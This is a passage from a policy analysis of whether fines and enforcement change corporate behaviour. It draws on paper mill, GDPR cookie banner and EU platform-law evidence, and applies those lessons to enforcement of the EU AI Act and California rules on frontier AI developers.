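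The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only about 0.11%, so doubling it would reduce them by roughly 7% if the relationship held over that range. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine.

The study also shows why cross-sectional results can mislead. More inspections were associated with more violations until Shimshack and Ward corrected for regulators targeting likely offenders. After the correction, inspections in the previous year were associated with fewer violations.

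Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills lied more after a fine. Mills reported similar results whether or not an inspector was present, and employees who falsified reports risked prison. The improvement after fines is also unlikely to reflect bad spells that would have ended anyway, because the average fine came more than five months after the violation and unusually bad spells lasted no more than about three months.

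AI developers have more opportunity than the mills did to learn from each other's penalties. There are only a few of them, the Commission is the sole enforcer of the EU's model rules, and every large developer has lawyers who would read the Commission's first decision closely. But a mill manager knew exactly when the plant exceeded its limit, whereas developers can honestly disagree about whether a safety test was adequate. Penalties also influence other companies only if those companies hear about them. If the Commission fined a developer quietly, or only sent letters to companies it didn't name, it would lose most of what made the mill fines effective.

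### Privacy fines and cookie banners

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is a closer model for the AI Act because it also covers technology companies worldwide and sets fines as a share of turnover. Some effects appeared before regulators had fined many companies. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared 294 websites, some subject to the law and some not, from May 2017 to December 2019. The number of trackers rose in both groups, but sites under the GDPR ended up with about four fewer trackers each (15%) than they would have had without it. The law had little effect on advertising trackers.

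The most useful recent evidence on the effect of fines concerns cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. European regulators require banners to make refusing as easy as accepting. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) uses web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries between 2018 and 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with a reject button rose from 3% to 31%.

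France shows the clearest link between a penalty and compliance. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, issued guidance on cookies, gave websites time to adapt, and began enforcement in April 2021, according to CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies*. At the end of that year it fined Google 150 million euros and Facebook 60 million because refusing cookies was harder than accepting them. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in compliance after the guidance or at the end of the grace period. After the fines, 16% more French sites complied by March 2022 and a further 22% by September. Google also redesigned its banner across the EU.

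Guidance looks more important than enforcement in the comparison between countries. Compliance had a correlation of 0.62 with whether a regulator had published guidance and 0.42 with the number of enforcement cases. Denmark had the highest compliance, at 61% in 2024, with 15 cases and no recorded fines, while Slovakia reached 43% with no cases or guidance. Neither correlation proves cause and effect, because countries that care more about privacy may have both more active regulators and more careful websites.

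The study is also limited because its method found only about half of the banners that a manual check did, its French sample contained just 81 sites, and one of its researchers works for the CNIL. A CNIL official quoted by Bertuzzi also says that fines have changed how large platforms behave, but regulators have an interest in thinking so.

The CNIL could act against Google and Facebook directly because it used the EU's separate rules on cookies. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads the case, and for many American companies that country is Ireland. Ireland's regulator has imposed over 4 billion euros in fines on large technology companies but had collected only about 20 million by the spring of 2025, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?*. The AI Act avoids this dependence on one national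 authority by having the Commission enforce its rules on models, but companies can still delay payment by appealing.

### Fines under the EU's platform laws

The Commission already enforces two other laws against large technology companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets transparency and safety duties for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the most powerful ones treat competitors and business customers.

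| Company | What the Commission objected to | Fine | From opening to decision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (DSA) | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive, barriers for researchers | €120 million | December 2023 to December 2025 | Appealed |
| Apple (DMA) | Limits on app developers directing customers to cheaper offers | €500 million | March 2024 to April 2025 | New App Store terms in June 2025; appealed |
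| Meta (DMA) | Users had to pay or accept the combining of their data for advertising | €200 million | March 2024 to April 2025 | New choice of less personalised ads from January 2026 |
| Google (DMA) | Favouring its own services in search; limits on app developers | €890 million in two decisions | March 2024 to July 2026 | New terms for app developers; tests of new search layouts |

These fines were small for the companies fined. The largest was less than a day's revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent. If fines worked only when they exceeded the gain from breaking a rule, these fines would have changed little.

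Yet most of the companies changed something. The Commission's decisions also order a company to stop the conduct, and under the DMA it can charge a company that doesn't comply up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about 55 million dollars a day. Apple announced its new terms as its 60-day deadline expired, but said it disagreed with the decision. Google began changing its practices before it was fined, during talks that the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes as constructive. The Commission was still assessing those changes when it announced the fine, and they may fall short.

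The AI Act does not seem to let the Commission impose daily penalty payments on providers of general-purpose models. If the threat of daily payments influenced Apple more than its 500 million euro fine did, the Commission lacks the more effective of the two penalties against these providers.

X's case took two years, although it concerned features anyone could see. After the decision, X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to fix the other problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. *X fined €120m for breach of EU’s Digital Services Act* (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025) reports that TikTok gave legally binding commitments to make its advertising more transparent on the day of the fine. A company that cooperates can therefore avoid a fine, and the regulator gets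 an enforceable promise without proving a breach.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government has treated these cases as attacks on American companies. PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reported that the fine risked renewing a dispute with Washington over free speech. Later that month, the State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, an architect of the DSA, from entering the United States, along with four people from European and British groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

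After the Google fine in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. A White House spokesman called such fines a form of extortion, Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reported, and the US trade representative also criticised the decision.

The pressure may have affected when the Commission acted. It had reportedly reached its decision on Google by March, and industry and civil-society groups accused it of waiting to avoid a confrontation, according to the Washington Examiner's *EU fines Google $1 billion over antitrust violations*. The Commission eventually issued the fine, and says it based the amount on the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breaches. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fine would have been larger without the pressure.

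Most of the developers that the AI Office would want to investigate are American too. If their executives expect Washington to intervene, they will think fines are less likely, and the AI Act will deter them less even if the Commission never gives way.

### What has changed among AI developers

The clearest change since the duties began is in the number of training summaries, which grew from five in mid-January 2026 to 80 by early December, after the Commission had gained the power to fine. One would expect this if companies respond more to penalties than to duties alone. But without a comparable group of developers outside the law, the figures cannot separate the effect of the threat of fines from that of new releases.

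Safety frameworks are harder to credit to the law, because at least a dozen companies had published one before California's statute took effect, most of them after the voluntary commitments made in Seoul. The law changed the legal status of these documents, and Anthropic responded in December 2025 by publishing a separate compliance framework for California and other regulators. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. In February 2026 it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance.

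Separating the documents lets a company make ambitious promises without each one becoming legally binding, but it also makes those promises easier to withdraw. If other developers do the same, the enforceable framework could become the least demanding one.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a wider comparison. Its staff collect public information and companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts grades each developer in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The grades convert to a scale on which an A is worth 4 points. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, between two editions of the index.

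| Developer | Code of Practice | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.64 | 2.67 | +0.03 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.10 | 2.31 | +0.21 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 1.76 | 2.08 | +0.32 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 1.23 | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| Meta | Not signed | 1.06 | 1.10 | +0.04 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Not signed | 0.62 | 1.12 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 0.37 | 1.02 | +0.65 |

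The three full signatories gained 0.19 points on average, while the three companies that refused or never signed gained 0.40. The largest gains came from the two Chinese developers, which had the most room to improve and have their own national rules. These scores are no evidence that the Code made companies safer, and only weak evidence that it didn't. Some indicators and panel members changed between editions, and a company can raise its score by disclosing more without changing how it tests. The index also covers matters that no law regulates, such as long-term plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The December edition predates both California's law and the Commission's power to fine, so it cannot measure the effect of either.

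External testing has expanded in 2026, but the law accounts for at most part of that growth. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their embedded evaluators after the summer's security incidents had damaged public confidence, and developers still largely decide who tests their models and when.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

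The law could have influenced this decision. Releasing the model anyway could have broken OpenAI's commitments under the Code and its own published framework, and the company would have had to defend its judgment to the AI Office. California was also investigating the company over the Hugging Face attack.

But OpenAI had held models back before any of these duties existed. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse, and in July 2025, weeks before the EU duties began, it delayed a model with public weights to run more safety tests. In September 2026, another incident involving OpenAI's agents would also have badly damaged the company's reputation, regardless of the law.

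Internal records could help settle the question, for instance if they showed staff citing the Code or the California statute when arguing against the release. Without such records, the decision shows only that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of its own tests. It doesn't show whether the developer would have done so without the law, or whether the law would lead a less cautious developer to do the same.

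### Whether compliance becomes a formality

Critics of documentation duties worry that companies will produce the required papers and carry on as before. Studies of cookie banners partly support this concern. Dimova and colleagues found that 69% of the sites they followed still had no reject button six years after the GDPR took effect, and they note that manipulative designs and sites that ignore visitors' choices remain common. Many companies bought banner software from specialist firms, but those firms did little to improve compliance. The improvements came mainly from website owners who chose to change their settings.

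A duty to report is less likely to become a formality when the regulator can check the content and punish a bad result. The best example is the paper mills, whose monthly reports each contained a measurement that an inspector could check against a legal limit. Frontier AI rules fall somewhere between the paper mill reports and the cookie banners. Officials can repeat a hacking test, but the company sets the threshold for acting on the result. The training summaries are closer to the cookie banners, since outsiders can't check most of the answers.

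### Whether the rules favour large companies

Compliance has fixed costs, which are easier for a large company to bear. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data for companies by 22%, and MIT Sloan reports that the burden fell most heavily on the smallest firms in the sample. The law may also have concentrated online advertising among fewer companies, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking.

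The same study by Demirer and colleagues also suggests that the overall burden was modest. Total production costs rose by 0.1 to 0.6%, because data is a small part of most companies' costs.

The AI rules place their heaviest duties on developers of very large models, which cost far more to train than a safety report costs to write. The duties are a greater risk for a start-up that has just crossed the EU's compute threshold and has to find evaluators, security staff and lawyers at the same time as companies a hundred times its size. But not all small firms want weaker enforcement. Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, criticised the EU's silence after the attack on Hugging Face.

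### Whether companies withhold products from Europe

Companies also say that strict rules deprive Europeans of useful products. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the July decisions forced the company to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from search results, and to weaken security on its app store. Walker was contesting the decisions, and the Commission had asked only for equal treatment of competitors, so the removals may partly reflect how Google chose to comply.

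AI companies have withheld products too. Apple launched its AI features on iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the United States, citing the Digital Markets Act. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not allow companies based in the EU or people living there to use them directly. Both cases began before the AI Act's duties for models took effect, and Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation, especially on privacy.

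Such delays cause European software firms to lose time to their competitors, and hospitals and researchers may get useful tools later. However, if a developer withholds a model from the EU because it cannot show that the model is safe, the law is working as legislators intended. A company with a sound safety case may also withhold a model to put pressure on regulators, and outsiders cannot tell from the delay which reason applies. European users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to EU law, as they did when Anthropic shut off Fable 5.

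### Early penalties or continued dialogue

Just before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Henna Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed justified penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its few staff on the developers of the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She did not want it to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning of them.

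A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. There are good reasons for this approach. The rules are new, officials are still learning how the models work, and a developer that expects a fine for every admission will admit less. If the Commission lost an early case in court, companies would also learn that they could safely resist.

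The research offers some support for both guidance and penalties. Guidance was associated with better compliance across Europe, and the 2016 meta-analysis supports combining cooperation with inspections and penalties. But the paper mills did not respond to formal notices without fines, and French websites began to change in large numbers only after the CNIL had punished Google and Facebook. Shimshack and Ward's explanation also implies that inaction weakens deterrence, because companies lower their estimate of the risk of a penalty each time they see a violation go unpunished.

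At its usual pace, the Commission could not use a fine to influence companies' behavior within six months. The CNIL issued its large cookie fines nine months after it began enforcement, and the same interval under the AI Act would end in May 2027. If the Commission opened a case against a developer in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did against Apple and Meta, it would decide in February 2028. At the speed of the X case, it would decide in January 2029.

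An early signal would therefore have to come from a public step short of a fine, such as opening a formal case against a named developer or ordering an evaluation of its model. Such a step would not end the dialogue, since Google negotiated with the Commission throughout its case and changed some of its practices before the decision.
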